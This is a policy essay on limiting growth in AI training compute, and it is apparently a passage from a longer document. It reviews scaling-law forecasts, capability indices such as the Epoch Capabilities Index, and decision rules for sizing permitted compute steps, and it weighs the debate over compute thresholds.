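Even a correct law for pretraining assumes that developers can keep adding fresh text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a working draft on regulation, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text and says that leading models used around 15 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 0.3·D², so a run would use the whole stock at 2.7e28 FLOP. Nardo's limit would first permit such a run in 2044. If compute instead grew 5x a year from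 Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, it would reach that level in about two and a half years. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the stock with less compute, at 5.4e27 FLOP for 100 tokens per parameter.

Beyond that point, a developer could enlarge the model but not the amount of new text, so the text term in the Chinchilla formula would stop shrinking. With the refitted constants, it is then about 0.010 of the 0.023 reducible loss. The curve would flatten towards a higher floor than the one fitted to smaller runs, although total loss would change little.

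Repeating text could postpone this. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps rather than the supply of unique text, so a developer could keep lowering the loss by reusing a sufficiently large and varied data set. Their argument is theoretical, and a regulator would want it tested on large runs with repeated text. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Since then, loss at OpenAI has fallen faster, as described in the first section, so any shortage of text has not yet visibly flattened the trend there.

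New training methods can lower the curve. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss as the optimiser that Ferbach and colleagues developed, a difference equal to about nine months of growth under Nardo's limit. The fitted exponents were nearly the same for all five optimisers, which supports Liu and Gore's view that improvements mostly change the coefficients. But the new optimiser's advantage over AdamW persisted or grew with scale, while that of Muon, another recent optimiser, shrank. Small runs may therefore give a poor estimate of how much compute a new method will save in a large run.

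### Reinforcement learning

A limit on total training compute also covers reinforcement learning, for which a law of pretraining loss gives no forecast. Developers have increased this part of training quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a curve that would predict the results, and found that a saturating one was more stable than a power law:

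R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R is the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. Far beyond C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), a power law like the one for reducible loss. As with the loss floor, early results may fit a low ceiling with a fast approach about as well as a high ceiling with a slow one.

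Khatri and colleagues tested their training recipe, ScaleRL, by fitting the curve to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The later results followed both curves closely.

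This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but only over a short distance. The two extrapolations cover factors of 2 and 2.8 (0.3 and 0.45 orders of magnitude), compared with four orders of magnitude for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. Each also predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, with the model and data fixed, whereas a regulator usually has to forecast a new run with a larger model. The team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them, so these curves also depend on the fitting range.

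The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model, and a developer can raise it. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased. Model size matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ScaleRL, notes that the mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Because the measure is a pass rate on a fixed kind of problem, a flat curve does not show that the model has stopped improving at harder problems.

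A developer can go far beyond the tested range in a single year, depending on how it divides its compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If a developer with that split were allowed 58% more total compute and spent the whole increase on reinforcement learning, its reinforcement-learning compute would grow 17-fold. If the original split were even, it would still more than double. A regulator who knows only the total would not know which of the two curves to extend.

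## From predicted loss to predicted capability

Apart from the curve for reinforcement learning, every scaling law described so far predicts loss, but a regulator wants to know what a model will be able to do. Researchers usually measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. To predict a benchmark score from a permitted amount of compute, a forecaster needs a second curve, from loss to score. Researchers also fit this curve to smaller models, so it has its own constants and errors, and the forecast of capability can be poor even when the forecast of loss is good.

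### How an S-curve magnifies a small error

A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it often follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Take an invented benchmark on which a model with loss L scores

S = 1/(1 + e^(50·(L − 1.90)))

A model with a loss of 1.90 gets half the questions right. Suppose the true loss is 0.02 below the forecast, which is about the size of the Delphi team's average forecasting error on its larger runs.

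| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Actual score if loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.90 | 50% | 73% |
| 1.80 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The same error in loss moves the score by about one percentage point at the bottom of the curve, 23 points in the middle and half a point at the top. For small errors, the score changes by about 50·S·(1 − S) times the error in loss, which is largest when the score S is 50%. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, loss falls only from 1.96 to 1.88 between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP, but on this curve that drop raises a model's score from about 5% to over 70%.

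An error in the curve's constants distorts the capability forecast as much as an error in predicted loss. If the midpoint is really 1.88, a model with a forecast score of 50% will get 27%, even if the loss forecast was perfect. The forecaster has to estimate the midpoint from smaller models, which may all lie on the flat part of the curve. Epoch AI points out that a very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. On a test with 100 questions, expected scores of 0.7% and 1.8% amount to one or two right answers, too few to tell the models apart.

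In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen studied how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), he found that performance is moderately predictable, but that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve. This is awkward for regulators, because the abilities that matter most are often those that current models barely have.

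### Why single benchmarks are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though a computer can grade the tests and every model answers the same questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

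Training compute is a good predictor of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer among everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the grader considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. The relationship was weaker still for accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if the correct option has the highest probability.

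Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly, but wrong if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude between cases with the same probability on the right one. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these shifts. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, helped little. They suggest modelling the wrong options question by question, but had only preliminary evidence that this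 could work.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a simple law holds at all. In the best case, they explain, a score is a straight-line function of a transformed loss, for example

y = a·e^(c·L) + b

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* predicted average error at about 20 times the compute. In a later reanalysis of 46 tasks from that paper, only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

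The original paper and the reanalysis are compatible, because an average can be predictable when many of its parts are not. The 39% includes only tasks that fit a straight line. Some of the tasks with sudden jumps might fit an S-curve, though a forecaster who had seen only the flat part would not have known where the rise would come.

Whether a task follows a clean scaling law also depends on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, with slightly different models and question formats. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance followed a clean law in the second project but rose and fell in the first, which gave models fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

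Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. Models trained on one collection looked better when they measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. A limit based on loss would need to specify the text used to measure it, and even then two developers' models could have the same loss but different abilities.

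Later evidence suggests that training data causes much of this problem. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that models with the same pretraining loss have matching capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser, provided that they share the same pretraining data. A developer that keeps its data fixed can use this relationship, but a regulator can't rely on it because developers keep improving their data and seldom publish it.

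### Better forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods do considerably better, at least over short extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. It used runs between 3e18 and 6e21 FLOP to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error under 3 percentage points. A factor of 6.7 is about four years of growth under Nardo's limit, or 14 months at the current pace. But the fit included only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method cannot be used on a benchmark where every small model still scores near chance.

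*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate when models must write out an answer. On the benchmark it studied, pass-rate forecasts were useful if the largest fitted model was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, where the relative error settled at around 10%. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The useful range shrank to about 1.5 orders of magnitude for forecasts of the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

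Other methods do not assume a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend each task's accuracy curve, using the scores so far and the loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts accuracy at 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints up to 80,000 steps, an extrapolation to about 18 times the compute. Because such methods rely on partial results, they could warn a developer during a run but are less useful to a regulator who must decide before it starts.

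The longest successful forecast comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, and it deals directly with the flat part of the S-curve. If small models score zero on a hard benchmark, the researchers make the benchmark easier by degrees until the models start to score. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word it writes. They then fit a single curve

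score = σ(p·log₁₀C + q·H + r)

where σ is the standard S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C is training compute, H is the amount of help, and p, q and r are fitted constants. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The researchers tested this method on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Without help, the models scored near zero up to 1e22 FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9e18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Using help from a stronger model and only runs of up to 1e20 FLOP, the researchers predicted the 1e23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same runs predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 1e22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. An ordinary curve fitted to just the three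 smallest sizes predicted too high a score. Across several model families, and with two harder benchmarks included, help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Three orders of magnitude is 15 years of growth under Nardo's limit, so this is a large improvement. However, the researchers already had the 1e23 model's results, and that model used about a five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their main results also leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, because there was nothing to check a forecast against. A regulator worried about an ability that no existing model has would have the same problem, and would also need someone to write worked solutions to the dangerous tasks.

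*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar division in the evidence. Accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but forecasts of accuracy have been noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. The paper also cites work showing that models can look more predictable after training on tasks like those in the test, which makes comparisons between older and newer models harder to interpret. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, reporting that a curve from loss to accuracy fits all 14 of its benchmarks with low error. This is evidence that the curve has the right shape within the data, but Chinchilla's first constants also gave the right shape within the data, so the fit doesn't establish that the curve will extrapolate accurately.

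### From compute to a capability index

Combining many benchmarks should smooth out some of the irregularities of each. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. From 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they estimated all these numbers together. The fit uses no information about compute, so it leaves open how capability depends on it.

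To find out, they looked at families of models that share the same data and methods and fitted

capability = k·ln(C) + b

Here k measures how much capability compute adds, and b measures the quality of the data and methods. There was enough data for three model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39, units of capability.

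Converting this to ECI points requires two models that appear on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and an ECI of 130, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and an ECI of 150, so one unit of capability equals about 24 ECI points. The conversion puts OpenAI's o3 at 146.7, close to the 146.8 given in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch has since changed how it fits the index, so the results below are approximate.

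| Models used for the slope | k | ECI points per tenfold increase | Points a year at 0.2 OOM | Points a year at 0.7 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

The last row almost certainly overstates the effect of compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. The 95% interval for k, 0.19 to 0.24, covers sampling error but not this bias. Within families, k is more uncertain than the average suggests. The newest family has the lowest slope, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. They trust that estimate least, but with only three families a regulator could hardly ignore it.

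These figures assume that training methods stay fixed, but developers improve their methods while they add compute, so the frontier's observed gain of about 14 points a year reflects both. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed the same, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. This is equivalent to about 7 ECI points a year, with a range of 2 to 12. Adding the 6.4 points from compute growth at the current pace gives between 13 and 14, close to the observed rate. This agreement is weak evidence, since their method attributes to better methods any gain that compute does not explain.

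If methods kept improving at the same rate under Nardo's limit, the frontier would still gain about 9 points a year. Cutting compute growth from 0.7 to 0.2 orders of magnitude would then slow the index's growth by only about a third. A shortage of compute for experiments might also slow the improvement of methods, but the slope k can't be used to estimate by how much.

Methods might also change k itself, so that a new technique would help more at some levels of compute than at others. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. The three families contain no reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the slope comes from a kind of model that no longer advances the frontier. A straight line fitted to the frontier models up to September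 2024 would have slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

Uncertainty about a single model's score is large compared with the gain expected from a year of compute growth under the limit. Epoch's interval for o3's score runs from 143.9 to 148.9, nearly three times as wide as the expected gain of 1.8 points.

### Points without a fixed size

All of these conversions treat ECI points as equal units, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI partly supports this assumption in its *FAQ*. It describes a 10-point gain as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

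Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI has units of constant size. He points out that the size of an ECI point depends on the S-curve that Epoch assumes. On that curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark counts for about as much as going from 27% to 50%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain counts for less than a third of the second. Ho and colleagues tried both, and the straight line fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data don't show which is right.

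Lewis concedes that this choice has little effect on the broad picture of progress. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. Some of the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024 could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the index may have corrected properly for the steeper slopes.

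The same objection applies to loss. A fall of 0.02 is always the same reduction in prediction error, but it may bring a small gain in ability at one level of loss and a large one at another. The index and loss also change differently as compute grows. At the average slope, ECI rises by 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas under the refitted Chinchilla law, the first tenfold increase above 1e24 FLOP lowers loss by about 0.05 and the fourth lowers it by less than 0.02.

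Time horizons disagree with ECI in the other direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that this time horizon rises exponentially with capability:

horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this formula, a year of compute growth under Nardo's limit multiplies the time horizon by about 1.33. A model that can handle one-hour tasks gains 20 minutes, and one that can handle 16-hour tasks gains more than five hours. The same annual steps therefore look steady in ECI points but accelerating in hours. Lewis doubts that hours are the true unit either. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If hours were the true unit, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

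A statement such as "this step adds 1.8 points" can still indicate that the next model should be better, and it can be compared with recent progress at a similar level. Most plausible rescalings of the index would stretch neighbouring parts by nearly the same amount, so 1.8 points should be comparable to about six or seven weeks of recent frontier progress. Comparisons between distant parts of the index are unreliable. A constant 1.8 points a year does not imply that the steps permitted in 2030 and 2045 would add equal amounts of capability, still less equal amounts of danger.

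A regulator can make the statement more concrete by converting ECI points back into expected scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). A model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Near the middle of each curve, a gain of 1.8 points would raise the score by about 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 4 on WeirdML. Neither figure is more correct, but anyone can check both after the training run.

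Percentage points can also be a misleading measure of forecast error, especially at the bottom of the S-curve, where forecasts seem safest. In the invented example, a small error in loss changed the success rate by about one percentage point, from 0.7% to 1.8%. If the task were breaking into a computer system and an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 49% to 84%.

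## Choosing the size of a permitted compute step

A regulator has to set a compute limit as a single number, however uncertain the capability forecast is. That number depends partly on the forecast from scaling research. It also depends on how large a capability gain the regulator will accept and how sure it wants to be that the next model will not exceed that gain.

The allowance is the acceptable gain. It should reflect how large a gain safeguards, testers and public institutions can cope with, so setting it requires a judgement about risk. It also has to limit the total gain over a period, such as a year. If it applied to each new model separately, a developer could train several models in a row, each within the allowance, with no limit on the total gain.

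### Three rules for the same forecast

The simplest rule is to permit the step at which the central forecast of the gain equals the allowance. This suits someone who makes many similar decisions and loses as much from a gain that is too small as from one that is too large, because the errors roughly cancel. But the actual gain exceeds the allowance about half the time.

A cautious regulator can instead permit the largest step for which an upper bound on the gain stays within the allowance. With a 95% one-sided bound, the gain should exceed the allowance only once in twenty steps, if the regulator has estimated the errors correctly. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) tested this idea on a different problem, deciding when a model should stop reasoning to save compute. Cut-offs that ignored estimation error often exceeded the target risk on new questions, while a rule based on an upper confidence bound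 is designed to keep the risk within the target with high probability. That guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a training run larger than any before it.

The remaining rule puts the costs into the calculation. Suppose each point above the allowance costs society c_over, and each point by which the gain falls short costs c_under. Let p be the chance of exceeding the allowance. A slightly larger step adds to the excess with probability p, and reduces the shortfall with probability 1 − p. At the best step the two effects balance:

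p·c_over = (1 − p)·c_under, so p = c_under/(c_under + c_over)

If an excess point is as bad as a missing one, p is 50%, which gives the central forecast again. If an excess point is 19 times as bad, p is 5%, which gives the 95% bound. Anyone who picks a confidence level is therefore also picking a ratio for how bad the two errors are, even if they don't state it. Stating the ratio lets other people dispute it.

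### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A regulator allows a gain of 10 points on a capability index. It expects a gain of 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, close to the average slope in the previous section. This slope has a standard deviation of 3 points. Other forecast error, such as noise in benchmark scores, has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the forecast gain from a step of s orders of magnitude is 9s points, with a standard deviation of √((3s)² + 4²) points.

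Under the central rule, 9s can be at most 10, so the regulator permits 1.11 orders of magnitude, or 13 times the compute. With a 95% bound, the condition is

9s + 1.645·√((3s)² + 4²) ≤ 10

and the largest step is 0.35 orders of magnitude, or 2.2 times the compute. For comparison, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives a factor of about 70 for each of the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the central rule permits 60% of such a step and the cautious rule about a fifth.

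The table shows other confidence levels, with steps rounded down to two decimals. The last column gives the ratio of c_over to c_under that would justify each level under the simple formula above.

| Confidence level | Permitted step (OOM) | Compute factor | Expected gain (points) | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (central) | 1.11 | 13 | 10.0 | 1 to 1 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 to 1 |
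| 90% | 0.50 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 9 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 99 to 1 |

The cost formula is exact only if the spread of outcomes is the same for every step. Here the spread widens as the step grows, so minimising the expected cost gives slightly smaller steps than the formula does, at 1.00 orders of magnitude for equal costs and 0.32 for a cost ratio of 19 to 1.

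Under the central rule, an overshoot is likely and could be large. A 13-fold increase in compute has a one-in-twenty chance of adding more than 18.6 points, nearly twice the allowance.

### How each source of error changes the step

Keeping the 95% bound and changing one error at a time gives the following steps.

| Change | Permitted step (OOM) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 2.2 |
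| Slope known exactly | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Slope error doubled, to 6 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Other error halved, to 2 | 0.61 | 4.1 |
| No other error | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| Other error raised by half, to 6 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The slope error grows with the step, but at a step of 0.35 orders of magnitude it contributes only 6% of the variance. It equals the other error only at a step of 1.33 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 21. The other error does not depend on the size of the step, and at 95% confidence it takes up 6.6 of the 10 points before compute has grown. A regulator who plans small steps would therefore gain more from better benchmarks than from a better estimate of the slope.

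The example also holds training methods fixed. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods would add about 7 points a year with no extra compute. The table gives the chance of exceeding a yearly allowance of 10 points, with and without that gain.

| Compute growth in a year | Methods fixed | Methods add 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM (Nardo's limit) | 2% | 38% |
| 0.7 OOM (current pace) | 21% | 77% |

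Nardo's limit easily passes the 95% test if methods don't change, but clearly fails it if they improve. Once better methods account for 7 of the 10 points, the central rule permits compute to grow by a factor of only about 2.1, and the 95% bound would require the next run to be smaller than the last. These figures don't include the uncertainty in the 7 points, which is wide.

### Adding a margin for form error

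Neither standard deviation in the example covers form error. A regulator can estimate the spread in the slope by comparing model families, and the noise in the scores by retesting models. But existing runs give little or no sign of a bend beyond their compute range, so the regulator has no data to calculate a standard deviation for form error and has to choose a figure by judgement. Setting aside 2 of the 10 points for form error would cut the permitted step at 95% confidence from a factor of 2.2 to 1.4.

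Past surprises can inform that choice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future improvements made after pretraining, based on estimates that existing techniques of this kind were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With the slope in the example, that increase is worth 6 to 12 points.

Later that year OpenAI released o1, which scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o despite practically the same pretraining loss. At 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, that lead is equivalent to about 53 times the compute, so a tenfold buffer would have been too small. The conversion is rough because it mixes two versions of the index. Heim and Koessler also expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations, and a factor of 53 is less than the 70-fold increase in compute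 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### The case for and against a margin

The main argument for a margin is that some harm may be irreversible. The regulator can permit another step if a model turns out weaker than forecast, but nobody can recall the copies if it turns out stronger and someone steals or publishes it. This asymmetry justifies a high cost ratio, although the assumption of a constant cost per point then becomes doubtful, because the worst outcomes may do far more harm than that assumption implies.

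Uncertainty can also raise the expected harm without changing the central forecast. Suppose expected harm doubles with every 5 points of capability. At the central rule's step of 1.11 orders of magnitude, averaging over all possible gains gives about 30% more harm than a gain of exactly 10 points, because exceeding the forecast adds more harm than falling short by the same amount removes.

Published uncertainty estimates have been far too small before, which is another reason for caution. The original interval for Chinchilla's allocation exponent was 50 times too narrow, and in one test of scaling laws, errors were five to eight times as large as the fits implied. Those failures concerned loss and model size, so they don't provide a fixed multiplier for the uncertainty in an index, but they make it hard to trust any stated confidence level of 95%. In the example, raising both standard deviations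 by half leaves almost no permitted step.

A margin delays the next model, so people wait longer for any benefits it would bring, and rivals outside the limit may catch up. In the example, the margin takes up most of the allowance, since the 95% step has an expected gain of only 3.2 points. A regulator still has to weigh these losses against the harm from too large a step, because treating them as zero makes p = c_under/(c_under + c_over) zero, and then no step is small enough.

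Critics can fairly object that a bound can be made as strict as one likes. In the example, a confidence level above 99.4% rules out even repeating the last run's compute, because the other error alone might raise the score by 10 points. Such a level implies a cost ratio of more than 160 to 1. Reducing the step from 0.35 orders of magnitude to zero lowers the chance of exceeding the allowance from 5% to 0.6%. Only using less compute than the last run could lower it further, so most of the remaining risk is a problem for testing and safeguards.

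The gain may also be smaller than forecast. With a step of 0.35 orders of magnitude, there is a 22% chance that the new model scores no higher than the old one. This is a good reason not to present the upper bound as a prediction, but it is not enough reason for the regulator to use the central forecast, because a disappointing model and a dangerously capable one are rarely equally bad outcomes. A disappointing model is less of a problem if the regulator can permit the next step soon.

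### Compute as a filter and as a limit

These rules are useful only if compute is a good enough guide to capability. Researchers have debated this mostly in connection with compute thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting and testing. The EU AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP, and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked used 1e26 FLOP.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker found no justification for either government's threshold. She adds that policy needs precise forecasts over long ranges,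 the kind of extrapolation researchers do worst.

Her leaderboard comparisons are strong evidence that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years and developers, since better data and methods can outweigh a large difference in size. But parameter counts do not directly measure training compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The comparisons also do not show that a developer gains little from more compute when its methods stay fixed, and the slope in the worked example assumes fixed methods.

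Heim and Koessler reply directly to Hooker. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but argue that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold. As an initial filter, it only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and developers can then test those models to find out which precautions they need. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it without learning trade secrets. Capability tests are more informative, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

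They compare this approach with ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and makes a fuller assessment only if it does. The comparison supports starting with a crude measurement, but it does not show how large a margin to use when extrapolating beyond the data.

A limit on compute growth relies more heavily on compute as a measure than Heim and Koessler generally recommend. They hold that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less definitive requirements, and that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must take. Forbidding a run is about as costly and definitive as a requirement can be. By their reasoning, a limit is easier to defend as a temporary precaution that the regulator can relax after testing. They accept such precautions, and they also make an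 exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies.

Hooker's alternative does not show how to choose a step either. Her threshold would move each year to cover the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of models under review manageable. But if every developer multiplied its compute by five, the threshold would rise too, so it could not slow growth in compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also recommends thresholds that move over time, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP.

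The projected number of models supports Hooker's case against fixed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP and 81 above 1e26 by the end of 2028. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) reports that Hooker has since returned to the subject in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

Reasoning models gave the critics a new argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. They would regulate companies that spend above a set amount on AI research or compute, because a model's training compute is becoming harder to count. For example, it is unclear whether the count should include compute used to generate synthetic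 training data. Their trigger determines which companies the rules cover, so a regulator would still need another way to set the size of a step.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, defends compute thresholds only as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a mechanism to update them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That claim has held up poorly because, by Anthropic's account, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

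In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) described a broad consensus that training-compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient by themselves. Ansari identifies the largest gap as inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. He cites work showing that a developer can stay below a training threshold and make up the difference by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.

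*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling could make regulation by training compute unworkable, and that a threshold covering both training and inference compute would depend on how people use the model. It also notes that the gains from inference compute can level off, so a GPT-4-level model might make poor use of 100,000 times as much. An allowance of 10 points for a permitted step therefore has no definite meaning until the regulator states how much inference compute the model may use in the test. Otherwise, a developer could stay within the allowance during testing and exceed it after release by using more inference compute, without training anything new.

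## Measuring after each step and revising the limit

A regulator can permit a small increase in training compute, measure the resulting model, refit the curve and only then permit the next increase, instead of setting every limit in advance. Each forecast then covers one step instead of decades, and if the true curve bends, the regulator has a chance to notice before compute has grown much further.

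Small steps also help with abilities that appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues report that early models in the GPT-3 project scored close to zero in arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2e22 FLOP. Small steps would not have made the jump predictable, but the first model with the new ability would have been only slightly larger than the last one without it.

### How much a smaller step helps

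In the previous section's example, the regulator expects a gain of 9 index points per order of magnitude of compute. The standard deviation is 3 points for this slope and 4 points for other forecast error. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the gain before the next measurement.

| Step (OOM) | Expected gain | Error from the slope | 95% upper bound | Bound with other error halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
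| 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
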